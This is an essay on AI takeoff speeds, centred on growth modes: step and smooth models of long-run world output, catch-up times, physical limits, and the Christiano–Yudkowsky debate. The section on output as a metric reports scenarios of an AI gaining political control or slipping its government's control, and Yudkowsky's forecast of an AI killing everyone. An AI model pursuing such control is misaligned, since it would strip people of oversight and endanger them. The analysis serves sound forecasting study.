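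A near-continuum of growth modes therefore helps the leader most when the leader produces its own progress. If the whole world produces that progress, the followers speed up too, and catch-up time shrinks as growth accelerates.

There are also reasons to expect followers to take as long to catch up as they do now, even if AI research speeds up. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's review, a commenter suggests that spying and leaks depend on social processes, which may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agrees that this would matter but is unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of leads. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* similarly predicts that a fast takeoff would accelerate AI development more than the rest of society, making it easier for leading projects to stay ahead.

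A LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit or impersonate. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Forethought expects much more diffusion by default. If American companies develop AI that can do all cognitive work, they will still want workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build improved robots, which could then build the next generation there. Rival AI companies would compete for this business, and a government that banned it would give up a lot of revenue.

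An obstacle must affect only the followers to keep them at the old doubling time while the leader moves to the new one. Secrecy, export controls and exclusive access to scarce equipment could do this. Unless the leader has already finished building, a chip factory that takes three years to build delays the leader as well as the followers, and may keep the leader from doubling every few weeks in the first place.

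### A small system in a large economy

Even a long lead may be too short for a small system to match the output of the rest of the world. A system that starts with a millionth of world output needs about 20 doublings, which take 20T in a single mode with doubling time T. If the lead lasts 10T, the system grows about a thousandfold and still produces only about a thousandth of what everyone else does.

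If the system can keep moving to faster modes, its starting size matters much less. Under the first table's assumptions, 20 doublings take 8.1T on the widest steps and 1.7T on the smooth path. These times are almost exactly as long as the endless climb takes, because the doublings after the first few modes take hardly any time.

In a Forethought example with a less extreme starting size, an AI company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive capital, the company would have to double its capital roughly once a month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

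In the same calculation with the step model, closer steps could let the company start with slower growth. On the widest steps, it would still have to start out doubling nearly every month. With steps of h = 3.16 and w = 2, it could start with a doubling time of about three months, and on the smooth path, about five months. But if its capital at first doubled only once a year, nine months would be too short even on the smooth path, and the company would only roughly double in size in that time.

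Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can. It therefore considers this outcome unlikely for a company, but adds in a later note that it is more plausible if a burst of software progress has first made AI far more capable.

These calculations assume that a system can reach the next mode through its own growth. If the minimum scale that Hanson suggested for each mode applies to the whole world economy, a small leader cannot reach the next mode by doubling its own output, because that barely changes world output.

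Suppose the world economy has to double w times before anyone can enter the next mode, and ignore its slower growth outside the leading system. If w is 8, a leader starting from a millionth of world output would take about 28 doubling times (28T) to raise the total 256-fold. On a near-continuum, it would take about 20T to become large enough to speed up noticeably. In both cases it would match the rest of the world after about 20T, before it had gained much from any faster mode. Whether the takeoff was local would therefore depend on whether the leader could keep the first mode to itself for 20 doublings, and hardly at all on the spacing of the later modes.

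Trade can enlarge the relevant economy in a similar way. In Forethought's equation for superexponential growth, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy three times as large reaches any given multiple of its starting size in a third of the time. A country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the rest if the other 75 percent traded freely and had the same technology, because that larger bloc would speed up sooner. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could reach that share through a lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies combined already have it.

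Economies also depend on one another for particular goods. No country can make advanced computer chips alone without a large loss of productivity, at least in the short term. Forethought argues that a dominant economy might accept such a loss, or separate from the others gradually, because a few bad months would matter little to an economy that doubled every year or faster. This argument is more convincing for a country with half the world's industry than for a company with one data center.

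Douglas Engelbart led a small group that tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 he proposed that computers could help people invent better computer tools, which would help them invent still better ones. His team's 1968 demonstration included the first computer mouse the public had seen, as well as hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a few key insights had not been enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

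Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change the people themselves, so his failure to take over the world is better evidence about small human teams than about a system that can copy and redesign its own workers.

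Production may need less outside help than invention does. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It found that such an economy could double about once a year with 2017 production methods and, once running, would need no inputs from the rest of the economy. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, but an economy that could manufacture its own workers could reinvest nearly everything.

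But the automated sector would start from a low base, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. Binder's calculation shows that a self-contained economy could sustain one faster mode with known technology, but not that it could discover the next mode alone. He notes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which is correct if the leader stays in a mode that doubles yearly. On the model's smooth path, two years would be enough to pass every mode.

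### Where physical limits end the climb

No system can cut its doubling time forever, since building things takes energy and energy systems take energy to build. A solar panel that requires 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to build more of them, even if nothing else limits it.

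*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026) estimates how short this payback time could become. It proposes a system of thin plastic solar film, which robots roll out across the ground, and iron-air batteries for the night. Each part needs to last only a year, because most equipment in a fast-growing economy is new. With 1,000-kilometer power lines and storage, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. The factories that make it and the delays in building them raise the shortest doubling time to 16 days.

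The shortest doubling time for energy supply is between about ten days and a month across several designs, with up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain. Nanotechnology that did all its work locally might double its energy supply in several days. These limits are for energy alone, and robots or computer chips might take longer to reproduce.

If the economy doubles once a year in the first new mode and the shortest physically possible doubling time is ten days, growth can speed up beyond that mode by a factor of only about 37. The next table applies this limit to a system that starts with a millionth of world output and can climb to faster modes through its own growth while the rest of the world stands still.

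| Step height and width | Further modes within the limit | Time to reach the fastest mode | Time to match the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 100, w = 8 | none | already in it | 20 years |
| h = 10, w = 4 | one, doubling every 37 days | 4.0 years | 5.6 years |
| h = 3.16, w = 2 | three, the fastest doubling every 12 days | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Smooth limit | all speeds down to ten days | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

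Close spacing still helps a lot, but the leader now needs at least two years. Starting size also matters again, because on the smooth path the leader has grown only about 76-fold when its doubling time reaches the physical minimum of ten days, and every remaining doubling takes another ten days.

Hanson forecasts a new mode with a doubling time of a week to a month, which would already be at or near this minimum. If he is right about its speed, there may be almost no faster modes of physical production for a leader to reach, and a local takeoff would depend on how long the leader remained the only one in that mode.

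Software has different limits, since a better program can run on existing chips without a new power station. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* compares the roughly 10^24 calculations a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime with the 10^29 it projected for training a future AI model. If each calculation were equally useful, training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient, and the essay does not treat the brain as the limit. That is about 17 doublings, enough for two growth modes of eight doublings each or eight modes of two doublings each. A system could achieve these doublings without building anything, but to outgrow the world's physical production it would still have to use its better software to build machines.

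## Steps or a smooth curve in the long-run record of output

The step model in the previous section works with steps of any height and width. Any evidence that economies have grown in such steps would be in the long-run record of world output, which some researchers have fitted with a series of steps and others with a smooth curve.

### Fitting a staircase to two million years

Hanson's 2000 revision of his paper on growth modes uses 54 estimates of world output, starting in two million BC. Most come from the economist Brad De Long, who extended modern figures back by inferring earlier incomes from population growth. For most of the period it covers, the series is close to a population count, so Hanson measures output by how many humans it could support at subsistence.

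His first model adds up several exponential terms, one for each mode:

Y(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + ...

Each c sets the size of a term and each T is its doubling time. All the terms exist from the beginning, but one that starts tiny and doubles quickly makes no visible difference for a very long time, and then outgrows the others within a few doublings. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004.

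One of the four terms is awkward. It doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, but it matches no obvious way of producing things. Hanson suspected that the fit needed it only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for things that can partly replace one another:

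C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's output and y is the new one's. When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum x + y. When a is very large, output follows whichever mode is larger and switches between them abruptly. When a is close to zero, the transition is slow. Three modes combined with this formula fit slightly better than four in a plain sum, with the same number of free parameters.

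| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, CES | Doublings of output, plain sum | Doublings of output, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | 3.2 | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | over 6.3 | over 9.2 |

Both the CES fit and the plain sum put the step up to farming at about 250-fold. For industry, the CES fit has a single 144-fold step, while the plain sum has a 15-fold step followed by a 4-fold one. The number of steps in the record therefore depends partly on the formula used to combine the growth modes.

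The world economy has never sustained the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES column. In that fit, industry overtakes the old mode only in 2020, and the doubling time of about 15 years in the late twentieth century is a blend of the two modes.

The fitted values of a are 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. The growth rate of the combined economy is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. At the fitted values, that weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent for farming and about 430 years for industry. Relative to what came before, the farming transition was much sharper, because it took about 1 percent of a forager doubling time, while the industrial transition took nearly half of a farming doubling time. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land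 and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

### Extending the staircase

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the height and width of each new step are drawn at random from the same distributions as those of earlier steps, so he can use past steps as a sample. He includes one step from before human history by treating the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging.

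If the next step were as high as one of the three past steps in the CES fit, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision depends on his choice of formula. The plain sum gives values from 18 days to four years, because it adds the two lower steps around the Industrial Revolution to the sample.

The dates vary even more. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes, it ends in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 under the plain sum. Under the CES fit, it ends in 1976, 1996 or 2072, and counting doublings differently changes those dates to 2067, 2075 or 2120.

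Hanson also refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the transition in 2060, although its estimate of the new doubling time barely changed. He concluded that such models estimate speeds better than dates. The industrial transition was already well under way by 1900, so a harder test would be whether the models could detect it from data up to 1700, when it had hardly begun.

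Hanson qualified the forecast, noting that faster modes may be impossible and that future steps may not resemble past ones. In the abstract of a later version, from December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. He did not estimate how many modes might follow. Even a slow next mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would end after forty years, and he thought growth would very likely reach fundamental limits within a few decades after that.

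### The smooth reading

The economist Michael Kremer explained the same acceleration without steps in a 1993 paper on population. In his model, more people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Output is Y = A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below 1 because land is scarce. For income per person, Y/P, to stay constant, P must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. Since the growth rate of A is proportional to P, the growth rate of P is too, which makes growth hyperbolic with b = 1.

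Kremer's two estimates from a million years of population figures, 1.03 and 1.22, were close to this. He also compared regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that those with more people had made more technological progress. But population cannot be the whole explanation, because industry began in Britain and not in China or India, which had far more people.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the smooth reading to output and added chance. The paper reached a preprint server in May 2026, but its data end in 2019. Informally, the model is

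growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + ε,

where s is the strength of reinvestment, B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy, δ is depreciation and ε is a random shock at every moment. A lucky shock makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster, so luck accumulates. In one batch of twenty simulated histories, output exploded by 3000 BC in one and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others.

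Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Projected from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate.

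The model fits much worse around the Industrial Revolution. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the results for different dates would be independent, and three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur by chance in only about 1 percent of series with his 14 test dates. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

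Since 1990, output has instead grown more slowly than the model predicted. Without random shocks, a curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year.

This slowdown is often used as an argument for steps, because growth within a mode should be steady. But Hanson's preferred staircase, the CES fit, also predicted too much growth. Extended from 2000, it has output growing 2.7-fold by 2019. Actual growth figures are not strictly comparable, because De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, worth a factor of four between 1800 and 2000. Even with a similar allowance, actual growth would be only about 2.3-fold. The plain sum, with its 15-year doubling time, predicts 2.4-fold growth, which is much closer.

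Kremer's model offers a reason for the slowdown. Its feedback loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, but world population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that AI could restore the loop by doing the work those extra people would have done. Growth would then return to the old accelerating curve without a new mode.

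### Comparing the exponents

The smooth case in the previous section used b = 0.83, close to the value Hanson's figures for farming imply. Roodman's B is also the power of output to which the growth rate is proportional, and his depreciation term is tiny, so the two numbers can be compared directly. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by 78 percent with an exponent of 0.83 and by 46 percent with Roodman's 0.55.

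Much of the gap comes from the foraging era. In Hanson's plain sum, growth sped up 57-fold between farming and industry while output doubled 10.7 times, which implies an exponent of 0.54, almost the same as Roodman's. The earlier step from foraging to farming implies 0.93. Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BC and so leave out nearly all of the foraging era. When he adds three estimates going back to a million BC, his exponent rises to 0.63. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar exponent of 0.5 to 0.75, with each doubling of the size of the world multiplying absolute growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75.

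In the step model, the lower exponent slows a smooth climb. A leader that starts with a doubling time of 15 years would need about 39 years, instead of 26, to pass through every mode. A series of 45-fold steps, one after every ten doublings, would also have an exponent of 0.55.

### How much the early figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asks whether anyone knows enough about early growth to choose between these readings. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Of the several archaeological datasets he examined, the best-grounded were, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least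 as well as a long-standing trend.

Garfinkel ran a regression on the population figures up to 1700 and got a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent. The interval includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so even if the figures were accurate, they would not show that growth had accelerated before industrialization.

Christiano, who favors the smooth reading, replied that a regression on noisy growth rates is a poor test and that comparing widely separated dates is better. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up before industrialization. He accepted that this argument depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of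 about 100 for the earlier period, which is quite plausible and would be consistent with steady growth. He thought the AD 1 estimate could be off by that much, and he provisionally agreed that the figures for those centuries were too noisy to use.

The figures for foragers are worse. Hanson had only two estimates from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been far fewer than the total population at the time. The second appears to contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying the inhabited area by the population density in the original source gives 9.65 million people, almost twenty times the published figure. That is more than the 4 million in Roodman's series for 10,000 BC, so there would be no steady growth between the two dates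 to measure. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson describes the data on animals, foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor".

Ege Erdil's essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that the foraging phase may have begun only around 200,000 BC, with a doubling time of about 10,000 years. The first step, from foraging to farming, would then be about 11-fold instead of 250-fold.

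Historians know much more about the Industrial Revolution, and the British figures show a less distinct step. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Erdil's essay cites estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and then by about 2 percent until the early twentieth century. The earlier rate implies a doubling time of about 115 years, an eighth of the doubling time for farming. The later rate is far below the 11.6 percent a year implied by Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time. If industry had started in Britain as a new sector growing at full speed from the beginning, the British economy should have come much closer to that rate. Erdil, who had argued for a sharp transition, conceded that these figures favored a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

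British growth does not fit a simple hyperbola either. Output per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew fivefold in the twentieth, so the growth rate about doubled from one century to the next. Hyperbolic models would have predicted about a fourfold rise.

### Testing one reading against the other

Replying to Garfinkel in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman mainly objected that almost nobody in this debate specifies what would count as a bad fit. If a model is a curve plus an unspecified error term, any curve fits. Researchers need to specify a distribution for the errors so that they can check whether the errors look random. If a model's errors are positive for a century and then negative for decades, the model has probably missed something. Roodman's own model fails that check, and he said he was open to the idea that growth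 accelerates in episodes.

He also thought Garfinkel used the wrong threshold in testing whether the exponent equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, since any exponent above zero gives hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel's regression rules out an exponent of 1 but not 0.4, and the upper end of its range is close to Roodman's estimate.

Christiano argues against steps partly on grounds of simplicity. A sequence of three exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola with noise, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He suspects that random histories from Roodman's model would look about as step-like as the real one. Fitting both models to the data up to each century and scoring their forecasts for the next would settle this, but nobody in the exchange did it. Erdil said he might run simulations, but he also thought a hyperbolic model could score better overall and still be worse at predicting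 rare, large accelerations, which are what matter here.

Roodman added that he knew of no simple theory, written as equations for how an economy changes from its current state, that would make growth accelerate in episodes. Weitzman's model of recombined ideas comes close, but it produces only one such episode.

Garfinkel relies more on historical detail. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farmers got almost all their energy from plants and animals, so he finds it natural that each kind of economy would grow at its own pace. He thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough limit. A growth mode would then set a maximum growth rate, and the average doubling time would be a poor guide to that maximum.

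In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says that explosive growth this century is plausible whether past growth accelerated smoothly or moved through distinct modes. He thinks the case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rest on growth modes, because a few modes need not follow any regular pattern. He suspects that perfect data would show a mixture, with gradual acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others. The dispute matters little for whether growth could speed up again, but it matters much more for local takeoff.

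### How often transitions happen

In an essay Metaculus published as an entry in a contest on AI progress, Erdil tries to estimate the frequency of transitions from the record of growth phases alone. He takes Hanson's figures of 8.9 doublings of output under foraging and 7.5 under farming, and assumes that each doubling has the same unknown chance of ending the phase. Industry has already lasted about ten doublings. He puts the chance of a transition at around 10 percent per doubling, so the median wait is about seven more doublings, or 140 years at today's pace.

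Even this simple model is sensitive to how one handles uncertainty. Erdil's full version treats the chance per doubling as unknown and gives a 14 percent probability of a transition within two doublings. The same calculation puts the median about 11 doublings away. Erdil also tried a distribution with a thicker tail, and the same two observations then put the median about 175 doublings away. Output would grow by a factor of more than 10^52 over that many doublings. He preferred the thinner tail partly because such long phases may be physically impossible.

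He used the result to argue against forecasts of transformative AI within a few decades. For a transition within two doublings to have a 50% chance, the evidence from AI itself would have to be about six times as likely if a transition were coming that soon as if it were not. He thought the evidence at the time fell well short of that.

Holtz, replying to Erdil, objected that two transitions are not enough to form a series. Calling them "phase shifts" suggests a common mechanism, but farming and industry may be two important events with different causes, in which case there is no frequency to estimate. Erdil answered that assuming the present growth rate will last forever is no better justified, and that every forecast needs some model. That is a fair defense of using a rough base rate when nothing better is available, but it does not answer the objection about mechanism. Without a common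 mechanism, the number of doublings in one phase cannot be used to predict the number in the next.

### Which innovations change the growth rate

A theory of what causes transitions could make up for how few there have been. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky proposed that the largest jumps come from changes in the process that does the optimizing. Natural selection produced animal brains, which can solve problems far faster than evolution can, and human brains added culture. People then invented both farming and industry without any change in the brain's basic design. On this account, a machine that could redesign its own mind would be a bigger change than either farming or industry.

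Hanson compared this theory with the dates at which growth had sped up and thought the match was poor. By the figures in his 2000 paper, the doubling time fell about 150-fold between the growth of animal brains and the spread of early humans. It then fell about 250-fold with farming and between 57-fold and 144-fold with industry, neither of which required a new kind of brain. Measured by growth rates, these inventions have mattered about as much as the arrival of the human brain.

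Brain size is not output, as Hanson acknowledges, so the 150-fold figure compares unlike things. The record also can't show the effect of language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and considers the point at which technology took on its modern character. Hanson's series has no observation between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, so a change in growth partway through that gap would not show up.

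Yudkowsky answered that one can extend growth curves only while their underlying causes stay the same. Human brains of roughly constant ability produced all the growth since farming began, so in his view that record is a poor guide to a period in which the researchers improve. This reply defends his forecast against Hanson's data, but it also means he can't use the data to support it.

Hanson looked for the cause of the industrial step in activities that were already growing at the new pace before the whole economy was. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that a network of specialists who exchanged written knowledge set the new mode apart. If he is right, the next mode may already exist in some small activity that is growing much faster than the economy. He pointed to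 computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he said such activities almost always slow down before the whole economy reaches their pace.

### Steps too small to see and modes nobody has entered

The record is better evidence that growth sped up in large steps than it is of how large each step was. The farming economy grew somewhere between 11 and 270 times as fast as the foraging economy, depending on when the foraging phase began. The industrial economy grew between 57 and 144 times as fast as the farming economy, and that increase may have come in two stages. The number of doublings in each phase looks steadier, at seven to nine, but the figure for foraging depends on a starting population that could be far too low.

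Large steps are also much easier to see in the record than small ones. Suppose growth under farming had sped up in AD 1, so that output doubled every 455 years instead of every 909. By AD 1000, output would have been a little over twice as high as without the change. Roodman's uncertainty range for the population in AD 1 is 75 percent in either direction, so an error in that one figure could hide the change entirely. Farming might have been a single mode or several small steps that the data are too imprecise to separate. A near-continuum of modes could look much like a few large steps if two or three periods of rapid change stood out from the noise.

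The record of world output does not include growth modes that no society entered. There may have been workable economies between farming and industry that no society tried, or that industry displaced before they had spread far enough to affect world output. Their absence from the record does not show that they were impossible. Nor does the record show which modes faster than industry are possible. Their number and speed depend on technologies that do not yet exist, so better estimates of ancient populations would not reveal them.

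## How often technologies have advanced in large jumps

Records of individual technologies are better than records of ancient economies. Historians know how fast ships crossed the Atlantic in 1850 and how powerful explosives were in 1940, so they can check whether progress came in large jumps or small steps. Both sides of the takeoff debate have cited such cases, mostly when arguing about whether very powerful AI will have weaker predecessors that are already important.

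### A slightly worse version comes first

In 2018, Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. He therefore expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI was already transforming. He thought this argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

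Part of the argument is that investors would fund a less powerful AI first. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits for those six months. Likewise, if there is a usable growth mode between industry and something far faster, investors will enter it first.

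This reasoning underlies Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual change, still gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

The test detects skipped growth speeds more than it detects jumps. A hyperbolic curve with b = 1 has doublings of four years, two years and one year, so it passes. If b is above 2, each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, and the curve fails even though it is smooth. The combinatorial model of Koppl and colleagues, with b near 3, would fail if output tracked the number of goods. An economy that went straight from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month would also fail, but it would pass if it first spent a few doublings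 in a mode that doubled every three or four years. The test therefore mainly measures the size of the gap between the industrial growth mode and the next one.

### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that output responds too late to be a good measure of either. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before growth speeds up. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established firms, and they need AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. But an AI might be able to gain political control with a single copy of itself, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run. He cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700,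 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

Christiano's test could therefore misclassify takeoffs in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and soon loses control of it. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, so output still takes four years to double and the takeoff counts as slow. In another, which counts as fast, profitable AI has alarmed everyone for years before a dangerous system appears, but companies take so long to deploy it that growth leaps from 3 percent to 300 percent. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures gave people a warning and whether many projects shared the progress.

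*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that if governments keep AI out of industries like housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools that do not make everybody rich.

These are good reasons not to use output to measure danger or who holds power. But a growth mode is by definition a pace of output, so only output can show that the economy has entered one.

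### Precursors that do not matter yet

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it in an online chat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes their positions. Christiano thought that language models such as GPT-3 were essentially the right technology and needed only steady scaling. Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how to build AGI, and that it would probably take people by surprise and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

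Yudkowsky agrees that every technology has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology will have even 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. He knew of no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's favorite example is the human brain. Chimpanzee brains share nearly all of its design, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, whereas AI developers will try to make every version as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a far more general one. He concluded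 that at least some small changes in design can greatly increase generality.

He also doubted that investors would fill the gaps, because they can't price an insight that nobody has had yet, and important inventions often come from places where few people are looking. The world was spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their airplane, and on software when about 15 people at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. No other team of that size, with that much computing power, was attempting it. He expected regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. In his main forecast, world output keeps growing at about its usual rate until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

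Christiano answered that jumps happen mostly where little money is at stake. A single programmer had often set the record in Go, so a large laboratory could gain years of progress at once. He estimated in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI was close to transforming everything. Leaping ahead of an industry that size is much harder. He conceded that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

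He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have reached that power first. When AI overtakes human researchers, it should be about as fast as they are, so if they had been doubling AI's abilities once a year, the next doublings might take six months and then three, but not ten seconds.

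Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet and mostly failed. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted wild events at the end and almost nothing before it. Yudkowsky thought recent events supported his view, and that Christiano's output forecasts depended on investors and regulators being much more rational than they are. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved.

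### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Both men relied on a handful of favorite examples. The research group AI Impacts tried to collect cases more systematically. Several people worked on the project from at least 2015 to 2019, according to the group's *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). The group offered rewards to the public for good examples. According to Discover magazine's notice, each submission was to be a paragraph with sources, ideally including a series of measurements over time.

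For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and extended its past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve to see how many years early a new record came. For example, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. At the average rate of those thousand years, that last increase would have taken about 5,600 years of exponential growth or three million years of linear growth.

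*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends. In these trends, ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | From 13 to 62.5 meters |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours |
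| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Far faster than the 1858 cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times as fast as the best liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | From about 2 to 4,500 |
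| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower, were clearly jumps of ten to a hundred years of progress. Grace counts 48 more that departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for her to be confident. Several famous inventions did not produce a clear jump in anything the group measured. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling quickly before penicillin was widely used, and two obscure cotton gins seem to have improved on their predecessors more than Eli Whitney's did.

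About a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of its total progress. Grace warns that the group looked at these trends because people suspected they had jumped, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. She also expects some errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections changed the list of clear jumps by more than three entries.

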